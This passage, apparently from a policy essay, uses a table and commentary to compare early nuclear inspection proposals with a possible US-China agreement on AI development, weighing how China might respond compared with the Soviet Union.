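| The leader pulls further ahead while inspectors work | Partial: the American stockpile grew, but bombs did not speed up research | Measurements of AI research, mostly at American companies |
| Danger from its own work gives the leader a reason to stop | Very little | Arguments and models about AI |

A government planning an offer that would bind its rival first would most need to check the second claim. When the Soviet Union objected, it had no atomic bombs, had just lost millions of people in a war, and kept nearly all foreigners out. China has nuclear weapons, AI companies close to the American frontier, and decades of experience with international inspectors at some of its civilian nuclear plants. It might object less than the Soviet Union did because it would be less exposed, or more because it has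 a better chance of catching up.
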